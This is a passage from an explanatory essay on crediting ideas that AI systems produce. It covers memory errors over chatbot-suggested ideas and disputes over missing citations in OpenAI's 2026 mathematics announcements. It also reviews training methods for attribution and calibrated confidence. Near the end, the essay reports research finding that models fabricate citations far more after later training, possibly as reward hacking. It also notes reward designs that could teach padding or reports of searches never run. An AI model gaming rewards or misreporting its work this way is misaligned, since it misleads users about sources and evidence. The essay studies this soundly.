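| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
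|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually claimed the idea as their own, so they did worse than chance. They were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The test may partly explain the errors, because it showed participants only the sentences, and many said they had used writing style as a clue. A sentence in their own style would suggest that the idea was theirs too. But the letter-writer would also see only the sentences if she reread her letter. The result fits Perfect and Stark's earlier finding that people who improve somebody else's idea often come to remember it as their own.

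These results are a good reason for the model to mention an idea's origin when it offers the idea, at least in work where credit matters. Zindulka and colleagues advise people to mark their drafts as they go and to record where the ideas came from as well as the text. The student with the research proposal could add a comment to the draft such as "Idea suggested by a chatbot, original source unknown, not yet searched." Such notes don't depend on anyone's memory, though people may delete them, and the study didn't test whether they help.

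In the experiment, people wrote short ideas in one session and recalled them after one interval, without access to the chat. Real projects take longer, and people can often reread their conversations. Zindulka and colleagues left the study of code to future research, though they cite earlier work in which programmers often mistook copied snippets for their own.

If the letter-writer returns a week later and asks for help with "my argument about Sunday closing", the chatbot shouldn't take "my" as evidence that she thought of it. If she asks whose idea it was and the earlier conversation is available, the chatbot should check it before answering.

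## Giving credit when AI results are published

The Sunday argument passes from the chatbot to the letter-writer to the council. A result that an AI company publishes goes through more steps. The model writes a proof, staff turn it into a manuscript, the press office announces it, and journalists report the announcement. An earlier author's name, or a doubt about where an idea came from, can be lost at any step. This led to public disputes over results from OpenAI between August and November 2026.

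### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science by an internal version of its Astra model. The announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The announcement originally claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

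One result limits how densely equal balls can fill a space of a thousand or more dimensions. Mathematicians find such limits with auxiliary functions named after Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Astra's proof studies these functions with the Mellin transform, which breaks a function down into powers of its variable. OpenAI also released an account of how the model found each proof, and that account presented the use of this transform as the first new idea.

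In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University points out that the idea already appears in Section 5 of a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. OpenAI had not cited that paper. Miller thinks the model surely trained on it, because he sees no other explanation for the similarity. It probably did, but the Mellin transform is a standard tool, and a model could also have arrived at this use independently. OpenAI owed a citation either way, because the paper came first.

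The paper was also easy to find. It was the first Google result for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" until OpenAI's posting overtook it an hour later. Anyone who looked up the idea after that would have seen the uncredited version first.

Miller suggests that OpenAI was careless, or that its models have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that they can't find the right citations. The second explanation fits what training does to sources, but it wouldn't excuse the staff who prepared the manuscript, since they could have run the same search. Miller told Scientific American that the omissions looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct. His own statement doesn't fully support that claim, because he stopped reading after the second page and documents only one clear case.

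OpenAI describes the accounts of how the proofs arose as the model's reconstructions, so readers shouldn't mistake them for the ideas' actual history.

Another of the ten results is about groups. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is "sofic" if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as you like. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a group that wasn't sofic, until Astra constructed one.

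The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics (2026), where Gábor Kun works, explains what the proof uses from earlier papers. Kun had shown that, after a negligible change, networks approximating certain groups split into well-connected pieces called expanders. Kun and Andreas Thom of TU Dresden then showed what follows when a good approximation sits on a single expander. Astra found a way to match the separate pieces and extract one expander, so that the Kun–Thom theorem would apply.

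The manuscript names both earlier results as principal inputs to this part of the proof. Readers of the announcement, however, would have thought that nobody had made progress for a decade, although the two papers date from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, and blamed the company's "big PR machine". The magazine's summary doesn't distinguish between the mathematicians' attribution and the company's publicity when it describes both results as using earlier ideas without proper citation.

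OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the sentence about a decade without progress. By 16 August, Miller had still heard nothing from the company.

The announcement discussed attribution only between people and machines. OpenAI wrote that claiming human authorship for an AI system's proof would misrepresent how it was produced, and took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. A company can do both without crediting the people whose ideas the system used.

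A poor write-up makes such omissions harder to notice. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen examined a third result, about quantum games, and asked to hear from any experts who found its calculations familiar. Yuen complained that the paper presenting the result spent too long on routine preparation and then introduced its crucial step in Section 4 without comment. A specialist who stopped reading before that section would have missed the step most worth checking against earlier work.

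### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can blow up. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had reached the proof in 88 hours.

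The proof uses an option in the official problem that lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out when they wrote down the problem, because they assumed it made no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, realised that it might matter.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes their method. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combine them into a solution that blows up. By 2023, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But the combined force was rough, so the remaining task was to keep it smooth, as the prize problem requires.

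Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. OpenAI's announcement gave the number of messages its agents had exchanged but didn't mention either man. The first version of the paper reportedly didn't credit them either and had only 16 references, though OpenAI later added more.

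The other dispute concerned unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year extending the same method with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August they proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They published the result 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

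Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. The company told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. He said he was not accusing anyone.

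OpenAI said on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. De-identifying a draft removes the names and leaves the mathematics. This may protect privacy, but it also removes the information a model would need to give credit.

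A day later, OpenAI issued a stronger but narrower denial. In a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system, even through training. That period includes the August breakthrough, which matters most, but excludes most of the year's drafts. The statement also does not mention Alpöge's prompts.

Information can also spread without anyone seeing a draft. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Such a rumour is valuable to a company deciding where to spend millions of dollars on computation. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had learned from his work which direction to take. OpenAI replies that it gave different groups of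 agents every version of the problem, with and without a force. If its dated prompts confirm this, the agents didn't need a tip about the force.

The company conceded priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force but maintained its claim to Navier–Stokes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different. Both could still depend on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, even if they keep the force smooth in different ways.

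The two sides also tried to settle credit in private calls and later disagreed about what they had discussed. Mills reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work and apologises for one remark.

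### Findings shared with a chatbot

Thom had a second complaint about the soficity proof. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing the "expander matching problem" with ChatGPT. After the August announcement, he asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered its training data and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied in one line that this had not happened.

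In September, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out an indirect contribution from Buckmaster and Alpöge's data. Thom concluded that OpenAI's earlier reply to him had been too broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. On 29 June he had switched off the setting that allows training on his chats, but that did not cover earlier chats. He did not claim to have proof that OpenAI had used them, and asked the company to disclose the basis for its denial.

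Thom's question is serious, because matching up the expanders is the step the Rényi Institute describes as new. But anyone who read the two earlier papers could see the need for it, because Kun's theorem produces many expanders and the Kun–Thom theorem needs one. Thom was surprised that Astra had taken this route when most researchers preferred methods from quantum games. That makes coincidence somewhat less likely, but an unusual trick that appeared in both the proof and his chats would be much stronger evidence against it, and Thom is well placed to look for one.

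The same question could arise in biology. Suppose a team finds an enzyme and tells a chatbot about it before publishing, and the chatbot's developer later announces that its own agents found the same enzyme in public DNA databases. Even if the developer never trains on users' chats, an employee might have heard about the enzyme elsewhere and steered the agents towards it. The agents' prompts could show whether that happened.

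A match would be weaker evidence of copying here than it is for a proof, because two teams who find the same enzymes in the same databases will report the same genes, whereas mathematicians can choose different labels and arguments. Signs of copying would have to come from something the teams chose for themselves, such as an odd search threshold or an invented name, or from a shared mistake.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

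In each of these disputes, a model could have drawn on published literature or on a user's conversation, or two groups could have independently reached the same result at about the same time (simultaneous discovery). More than one of these explanations can be true, since two groups may independently take the same next step from a paper that both have read.

| Possible origin | What would support it | What would count against it |
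|---|---|---|
| Published literature | A log of an agent opening the paper, or a copy in the training data, together with matching details that the authors could have chosen differently | No copy in the training data or logs, and an argument that differs in those details |
| A user's conversation | Records that the conversation entered the training data, or that an agent or employee opened it, and details in the result that appear nowhere else | Training data collected entirely before the conversation, and complete access records in which nobody opened it |
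| Simultaneous discovery | Dated drafts and logs in which each group has the key step before it could have learned of the other's | Contact between the groups before one of them found the key step |

Companies hold most of this evidence. OpenAI says its agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the company could check within minutes whether its logs contain the titles of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. If an agent opened one of those papers, OpenAI should cite it. If none did, the model may still have learned the method in training.

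Users have their own chats but can't see how the company used them. According to Mills, OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Even a user who remembers changing the setting can't verify which earlier conversations were used to train which model. An independent auditor could compare the company's records with the chats under a confidentiality agreement, so the company could support a denial that it trained on them without publishing private data.

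OpenAI could also give the problem to a version of the model whose training data predate the disputed conversations. If that version found the same proof, the conversations were not necessary. If it failed, the reason might only be that it is a weaker model. The test would cost little for the soficity proof, because all ten August results together took about $2,000 of computation. Rerunning Navier–Stokes could cost millions.

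Published work needs a citation whichever explanation is right, but for private work the explanation matters much more. If OpenAI never had access to Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, it could not have cited them, and acknowledging their work as concurrent is enough. If its model learned from the drafts, their work is a source, and OpenAI used it before they had chosen to publish it.

### Yang–Mills and review before release

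After the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI changed how it published. On 21 September it announced an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. By then its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. On 6 October it released over 700 files of mathematics at once. On 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand three new results.

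One of these results included a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a precise mathematical object. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, withheld the proof while they checked whether it was correct and fairly attributed. They published their findings on 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

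The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the earlier work that the construction relies on was "not properly credited". Although a computer had confirmed the proof, people who knew the field were still needed to get the credit right.

The committee's statement does not name the earlier work, so readers learn that OpenAI owes credit but not to whom. It also includes no reply from OpenAI on this point. Even so, the committee published its warning on the same day as the remaining proof files, whereas in August readers had to discover the missing citation themselves.

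### A procedure for publishers

Publishers should first save the evidence, including the prompts, the agents' messages, the pages they opened, the model version and the dates. Nobody will read all 2.7 million messages behind the Navier–Stokes proof, but a program can search them for authors and titles. A model's retrospective account can't replace these records. Staff who guided the work should also record what they already knew and what rumours they had heard. Without such records, OpenAI would struggle to answer Buckmaster's question about where it got its direction, even if his work had played no part.

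The publisher should then pay at least two specialists to look for prior work. They should be asked where they have seen each important step before, which is a different job from finding errors. They need a short summary that puts the crucial steps first, and it should also go to the people whose papers the proof most resembles. Those people benefit from receiving credit, so somebody else should check their claims. A company that spends $2,000 on ten results might easily spend $20,000 on this review, but if it doesn't, people like Miller do the work unpaid after publication.

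Understanding a proof also helps with credit, because nobody can be confident that its citations are complete if nobody has read it. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) notes that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his proof to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. So far as Gamburd knew, nobody had yet read all 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

The next step is to state what remains unknown. Requiring authors to disclose their use of AI does not ensure that they do this. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that required such disclosures. He writes that the policy was too vague to be of any use in practice. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to help. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require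 detailed disclosures, and his essay begins with one that lists each task he gave to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those details say what the model did, but readers also need to know where its ideas may have come from. For the sphere-packing result, a suitable note might have read:

> "Astra produced this proof. Its use of the Mellin transform appears in a 2016 paper by Miller and a co-author, which we found after the proof was complete. We do not know whether the model learned the idea from that paper. Two specialists spent a week looking for earlier versions of the other main steps and found none. They did not search unpublished work."

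The announcement should include a shorter version, and the specialists should approve any claim such as "first" or "no progress". The manuscript on soficity credited Kun and Thom, so checking only the manuscript would not have caught the problem. A similar check might have prevented the October 2025 announcement that GPT-5 had "found" solutions to open Erdős problems.

During the review, the publisher should hold the result for a short period fixed in advance. Douglas and colleagues compare this to the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds submissions for moderation, though they think questions about a result like theirs need longer. A fixed end date stops a publisher from using an unfinished review as an excuse for secrecy.

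Fear of losing priority makes people publish early. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on their papers but released them sooner after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers could only be described as "AI slop". Authors can protect their priority by publishing a cryptographic hash of a manuscript, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The code reveals nothing about the proof, and when they release the manuscript, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that it matches.

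Finally, the publisher should make it easy to report mistakes and should correct them visibly. Miller couldn't find a contact address for the August paper. Scientific American set a better example in the article where it criticised OpenAI. The magazine had misdescribed Thom's part in the earlier papers, and a note at the end gives the date of the correction. If a company silently rewrites a claim, people who saw the original won't learn that it was wrong. The correction should also name the earlier authors and link to their work.

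Smaller publishers can do less, and the letter to the council needs none of the steps below. A columnist who uses a chatbot's argument can save the chat, ask a colleague who knows the subject whether the argument sounds familiar, and correct the online version if a reader identifies the source. A company releasing code should keep the prompts with the project's history and search public repositories for any unusual function. It can't search other customers' private code, so it should not promise that nobody else wrote the function first.

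### The case against holding results back

If a finished proof is withheld, other mathematicians may spend months on a problem that somebody has already solved, while a few insiders get a head start on working out what follows from the proof. News of the proof often leaks anyway, and then people act on rumours, as OpenAI did in September.

Open release can also be the quickest way to find missing credit, because a committee of five is less likely than a wide readership to include someone who recognises a particular step. Miller identified the 2016 paper within two days of the August announcement, and the Rényi Institute had published its account of Kun's contribution by the next day.

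Douglas and colleagues took these objections seriously. Although they had found it valuable to check material before release, they decided not to delay any more of it, because they thought the group that applies such a policy should not also set it. They want physicists to discuss the matter openly first, preferably under a professional society. In the meantime, they released everything else OpenAI had given them, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems they knew of.

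Gamburd worries more broadly that mathematicians will start to keep their work secret so that AI companies can't take it. In the sixteenth century, Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his solution of the cubic equation only under an oath of secrecy. Journals later gave people a reason to publish by crediting whoever printed a result first. AI companies would add to the secrecy if they held back results for a long time, but repeated failures to credit people who publish openly would add to it too.

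Gamburd also observes that, in the past, publishing a result announced it, identified its contributors and showed that somebody understood it. A model's proof can announce a result without identifying its contributors or showing that anyone understands it. That suggests releasing the proof promptly but not claiming it is new until specialists have checked. Other people could then use the mathematics and help to find its sources.

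This works less well when many results are released at once. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship. Labelling each file "unassessed" would be honest, but it would leave hundreds of literature searches to people who never asked for the work. A company that produces results faster than specialists can review them should at least pay for the reviews, starting with the results it plans to publicise.

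For most mathematics, delaying publication by a week or two to search for earlier work seems worthwhile. OpenAI says the Navier–Stokes question had been open for roughly 90 years, and few people would have suffered if the answer had come out on 22 September. But people may be harmed while they wait for a medical finding or a report of a serious software flaw, so the publisher should release these at once, with a note that the search for earlier work is unfinished.

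## Training models to attribute

Publishers would have less to look up if models named more of their sources. Developers can train models to do this during pretraining by labeling documents so that the model learns which document a fact came from. They can also do it after pretraining by rewarding the model for finding real sources, stating its confidence honestly or saying that it doesn't know.

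Most of these methods need training questions about ideas whose source is known. Nobody knows the source of the Sunday argument, so a developer has to train the model on other ideas and hope that the habits carry over.

### Attaching labels to documents

Khalifa and colleagues introduced source-aware training in 2024. They generated 100,000 short documents about fictitious people, each mixing facts about two to four of them, such as where Lora Johnston works. Every document had an identifier made from the first three letters of each person's surname, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with the identifier after each answer, which taught the model to produce identifiers it had already stored. They tested it on questions about the other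 half.

The label's position strongly affected whether the model cited the right document. When the label appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model answered questions about the second half but rarely cited the right document. A label at the end teaches the model to predict it from the whole document, whereas a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the label after every sentence worked better. The model then ranked the right document first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. But the repetition made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Another version, which took less compute, kept one label at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the label.

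Attribution is harder to train on real documents. *Cite Pretrain* used 392 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as labels. Adding titles to the text helped little, even when the researchers repeated them after each fact. They then had language models write questions and answers from the documents. Some questions named a document and asked what it contained. Others required facts from several documents, and their answers gave a title for each fact. The questions and answers added about seven times as much text as the original collection contained.

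The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct.

| Questions about | Titles only, 7-billion-parameter model | Titles with questions and answers, same model | Titles with questions and answers, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 24.1 | 30.9 | 40.9 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| Fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | 30.8 |

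GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93% for its answers about the scientific papers and zero for its citations. Knowing a fact and knowing its source are evidently separate skills, and training can improve the second.

Most citations were still wrong. Sometimes the model chose a document because its title seemed to fit the claim. For example, it credited a claim about Boston's free digital literacy workshops to "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which did not contain the claim. Another answer correctly explained why online communities crumble as they grow, but cited a document about the far right in Canada.

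A model also needs more than memorised labels to attribute its own answers. One trained with questions and answers on the fictional documents named the right title 95.2% of the time when given a whole document, but only 54.2% of the time when it had to start from its own answer to a question. Showing a model the labelled documents more often, without the questions, raised its accuracy on whole documents from 27.0% to 74.6% but lowered its accuracy on its own answers from 7.8% to 6.0%.

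It is unclear whether any of this would work at full scale. OLMo's training data are nearly 12,000 times as large as this collection, and few developers would pay to make them seven times as large. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would help readers check facts but do little for the librarian with a blog. A title also identifies a document, not the person who had the idea, so a model that learned Pomerance's strategy from a textbook could cite the textbook correctly without crediting Pomerance.

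Developers already attach labels in much larger training runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers kept the labels but stopped training the model to predict them. A label in front helps a model predict the text that follows, but citing requires predicting the source from the text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also tests labels placed after the text, which the model learns to predict. In *MAPLE* (2026), keeping web addresses in news text modestly improved performance on questions whose answers depend on the country. These projects aimed at efficiency or accuracy, so they show that labelling is practical but not that it improves citation.

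Code would suit this kind of training because a repository already has a unique name and usually a licence. The two citation experiments didn't include any code.

### Training a model to quote

A developer can also train a model to reproduce trusted text word for word, so that a program can find the passage afterwards. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each of 20,000 questions several times. A program measured what share of the 25-character stretches in each answer also appeared in Wikipedia. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the answer with the larger share, choosing pairs of similar length so that it wouldn't just learn to write longer or shorter answers.

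For a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the share rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on similar questions and from 26.8% to 41.4% on a different set. The model lost between 0.7 and 1.6 points on four tests of general ability. It did better on a test of common misconceptions, though it seemed to decline questions a little more often.

The score treats many short matches like a few long ones. "Can only come at the weekend" has 28 characters, so it would count as a quotation if it appeared anywhere in Wikipedia. A model could raise its score with stock phrases that give no information about a source.

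Training a model to quote rewards neither quotation marks nor a source's name, so on its own it teaches the model to copy more wording without credit. It makes sense only with a tool that finds each quoted passage, marks it as a quotation and links to its source. Even then, a model trained to quote Wikipedia would probably give an encyclopedia's version of an argument rather than the columnist's.

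Copying from text in the context is a separate problem. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a component that points to an earlier position in the context and copies the token there. Their model's probability for the next token v is

p(v) = (1 − λ) × p_LM(v) + λ × p_copy(v)

where p_LM is the ordinary prediction, p_copy is the prediction from copying, and λ is the weight the model gives to copying. A developer could log these pointers to record which retrieved page a phrase came from. Godey and Artzi built the component to improve language modelling and did not test this use. The pointers also can't reach back into the training data.

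### Rewards for citations

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a citation reward for a research agent. The program splits an answer into claims, which a language model then scores. A cited claim gets 1 point if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. An uncited claim gets 1 point if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. A separate format score is the share of citations that refer to text the agent retrieved.

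The weight given to each part of a citation reward affects what the model learns. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60% of its citation reward for support and 40% for structure. If it measures structure as *DR Tulu* measures format, an answer that cites only real but irrelevant pages scores 0.4, while one that needs citations and has none scores 0. The agent would then earn more reward by citing whatever the search returned than by admitting that it had found nothing useful.

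The format score in *DR Tulu* is also zero for every answer without citations, even those that need none. This matters little for research reports, which nearly always cite something. In everyday conversation, the same reward would teach a chatbot to add unnecessary citations, for example to advice about bread.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) limits padding in AI-written peer reviews by restricting the number of references, typically to between two and five. Its reward also discourages needless searching. A maximum is sensible, but a minimum can cause padding because a model with one good source has to find a second.

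All these rewards measure whether a source supports a claim. Citing the librarian's original post earns the same score as citing a column that repeats it, so these rewards can't teach a model to credit the right person.

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closer to rewarding a model for giving credit. They hid a citation in a passage from a published paper and had a model search Semantic Scholar for the missing source. The model earned 1 point for choosing the paper that the author had cited and nothing otherwise. On 299 test passages from later publications, training on 350 passages raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8%. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, reached 72.0% without this training.

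The model could choose only papers it had retrieved, so it could not invent one. But Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose source could be found by searching with the passage's own words. The top search result for the first eight content words was the correct source 35.5% of the time. So this training probably wouldn't help much when an idea from a paper about adjacency matrices reappears as a "resonance graph". The reward also treats the author's choice of citation as correct, so if authors habitually cite a famous retelling, the model will learn to do the same.

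### Rewards for declining and for honest confidence

*ATTRICITE* gives zero both for a wrong paper and for no choice at all, so the model loses nothing by guessing. A developer can instead use the scoring rule that gives one point for a right name, subtracts three for a wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". But if 40% of the model's names are right at the start of training, naming a source every time earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, while declining every time earns zero. The model might therefore learn to decline every time before it learns to tell which names it is likely to get right. This outcome isn't inevitable, since *Cite Pretrain* mentions an earlier system, GopherCite, that learned to abstain when unsure.

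Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence along with its answer. Their reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The table applies it to questions about who made an argument.

| Answer | c | q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong columnist, with 90% confidence | 0 | 0.9 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
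| The right columnist, with 60% confidence | 1 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 |
| "I don't know who made it", with no confidence in any name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a name has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The reward's slope as q changes is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q = p, which means the model does best by stating its true confidence. The reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the most likely name.

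Some penalties for miscalibration reward a model for giving up on a good answer. With a logarithmic penalty, a name that has a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by naming somebody who is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn zero.

For attribution, the squared version still gives the model no reason to say "I don't know". That answer earns zero, while a name with probability p of being right earns p² on average, which is never negative. A name with a 10% chance earns 0.01, so the model would learn to name somebody every time and attach a low confidence to unlikely names. The chatbot would then need a separate rule for hiding those names.

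One possible remedy, which Damani and colleagues did not test, is to subtract t² whenever the model names a source, where t is the minimum confidence it should have before naming one. The expected reward becomes p² − t², which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the rewards in the table change to −1.37, 0.28 and 0. The hesitant right answer still gets a positive reward, but a model that is 60% sure would average −0.20 if it named anyone, so it should decline.

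Damani and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After ordinary training for correctness, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the new reward reduced the gap from 46 points to 21.

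The improvement doesn't always carry over to other kinds of questions. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tested a reward based only on the squared error. The reward reduced the gap from 42 points to 16 on trivia like that used in training, but the gap stayed at about 32 or 33 points on school mathematics problems. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

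These experiments show better calibration about facts and mathematics, but none of them tested whether a model could say whose idea something was. The method may well work for names, since "Who proved this?" is also a factual question. But when many people have repeated an argument, a developer may not know which name to count as correct, and the reward cannot be calculated without a value for c.

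### Teaching a model what to say

Even a well-calibrated model needs to learn when and how to mention a source. The most relevant experiment concerns information that a user or tool supplies. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON", followed by whatever had changed the answer, or by "none".

To produce the training examples, the researchers gave a model a question and, for instance, a user's suggested answer. They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had adopted the suggestion but gave that answer at most once without it, they counted the suggestion as influential. If the model gave the same answer at least three times without it, they didn't. They corrected the final line to match and trained the model on the result.

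Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model credited none of the suggestions that had changed its answers. After training, it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of those that had made no difference. Larger commercial models did poorly without this training. GPT-5 mini, for example, credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others.

The comparisons suggest how to teach statements about origin more generally:

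- The examples have to be true. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the final lines among the answers, the model learned the format but did no better than chance.
- The training has to cover the text that users read. A model trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning did so there, but still never credited them in its final answer.
- Each kind of source needs its own examples. After training on users' suggestions alone, the model wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool's output had determined the answer.

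A chatbot trained this way could more reliably recognize when an argument isn't from the article the user pasted. It still couldn't identify the argument's source, because withholding a training document and asking again would require retraining the model. Users might also take "RELIED ON: none" to mean that the model invented the idea, so "RELIED ON: nothing in this conversation" would be clearer.

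To teach a model to attribute ideas it learned in training, a developer could write examples like the replies about bread, the research proposal and the library. Each example would have to match what the model had done. For instance, "I searched and found nothing" should appear only after a real search, or the model may learn to report searches it never ran. To get truthful examples of "I don't know", the developer could choose some ideas and keep every known text containing them out of pretraining, so that the model has no basis for naming their authors.

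Written principles could cover situations that the examples miss. One might read: "Say that an idea's origin is unknown when this could change what the user does with the idea." A model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against the principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten version. The same principle would apply to a wedding speech or a business plan without a separate example for each.

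There is little evidence on whether this would improve attribution. Zhou and colleagues put their rule in the prompt, telling models to name information only if the answer would change without it. The 8-billion-parameter model still missed 96% of the influential suggestions, and a 14-billion-parameter model missed 41%, up from 19% under the original instruction. Training on a principle may work better than stating it in a prompt, but developers shouldn't assume that a model will follow a rule about sources just because the prompt includes one.

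### When training makes citations worse

People who compare answers during training may prefer the one with more references, especially if they don't check them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in twelve versions of open-weight models, taken from different stages of training. The models answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before the later stages of training and 56.7% afterward.

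Naboulsi also gave the same models prompts with and without a request for citations. The request raised fabrication sharply in models that had been through later training but not in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. This is better evidence than Naser's that requests for references lead to invented ones. Longer answers explain part of the effect, but asking for citations still raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for an equally long answer did. That figure was 12.6 points before Naboulsi corrected the analysis.

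Naboulsi then trained a program to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations. It chose the later models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. A grader that doesn't check whether cited works exist would therefore reward fabrication.

That doesn't prove that graders caused it. Models may invent references after later training because they have become better at following instructions, including ones they can't follow honestly. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it did not. To settle the matter, researchers would need to train the same model with different rewards.

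Each method can fail in its own way, and a developer can watch for the signs.

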